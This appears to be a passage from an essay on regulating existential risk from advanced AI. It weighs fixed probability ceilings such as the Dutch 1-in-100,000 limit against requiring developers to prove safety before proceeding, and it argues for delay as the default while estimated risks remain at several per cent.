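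The main advantage of a fixed ceiling on the probability is that nobody has to put a price on the loss, but somebody still has to choose the number. The Dutch limit for individuals, 1 in 100,000 a year, would allow the same yearly chance of killing everyone, or about 0.1 per cent in a century. A ceiling also gives developers no reason to reduce the risk further when doing so is cheap, so it works best together with optimisation, as in ISO 2394. And it offers little protection if a developer can meet it with a single calculation that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

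Society could instead refuse to proceed until developers have shown that the risk is small. This puts the burden of proof on the people who create the risk and best understand the system. The usual objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

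At that level, refusal is easy to defend. In the extended model, a year's delay is at most as bad as a 0.6 per cent risk, so it is worthwhile if it lowers a 5 per cent risk to 4 per cent. But once the risk is as low as 1 in 10,000, spending another year to reduce it to 1 in 100,000 would do far more harm than good, assuming that AI delivered such large benefits and that future generations didn't count. A refusal therefore needs a stated standard of proof that developers can meet, preferably with several independent arguments.

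For ρ above 10, the JCSS clause calls for a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that nobody should build the structure. The $40 trillion example, with a ρ of about 4 million, would need such an analysis. For the most dangerous AI systems, the estimates may be too uncertain for the analysis to give any result, so the authority needs a default. Not proceeding is the better default while credible estimates of the risk remain at several per cent, because society can end an unnecessary delay but can't undo an extinction. People would die during the delay, which is a reason to fund the missing research quickly.
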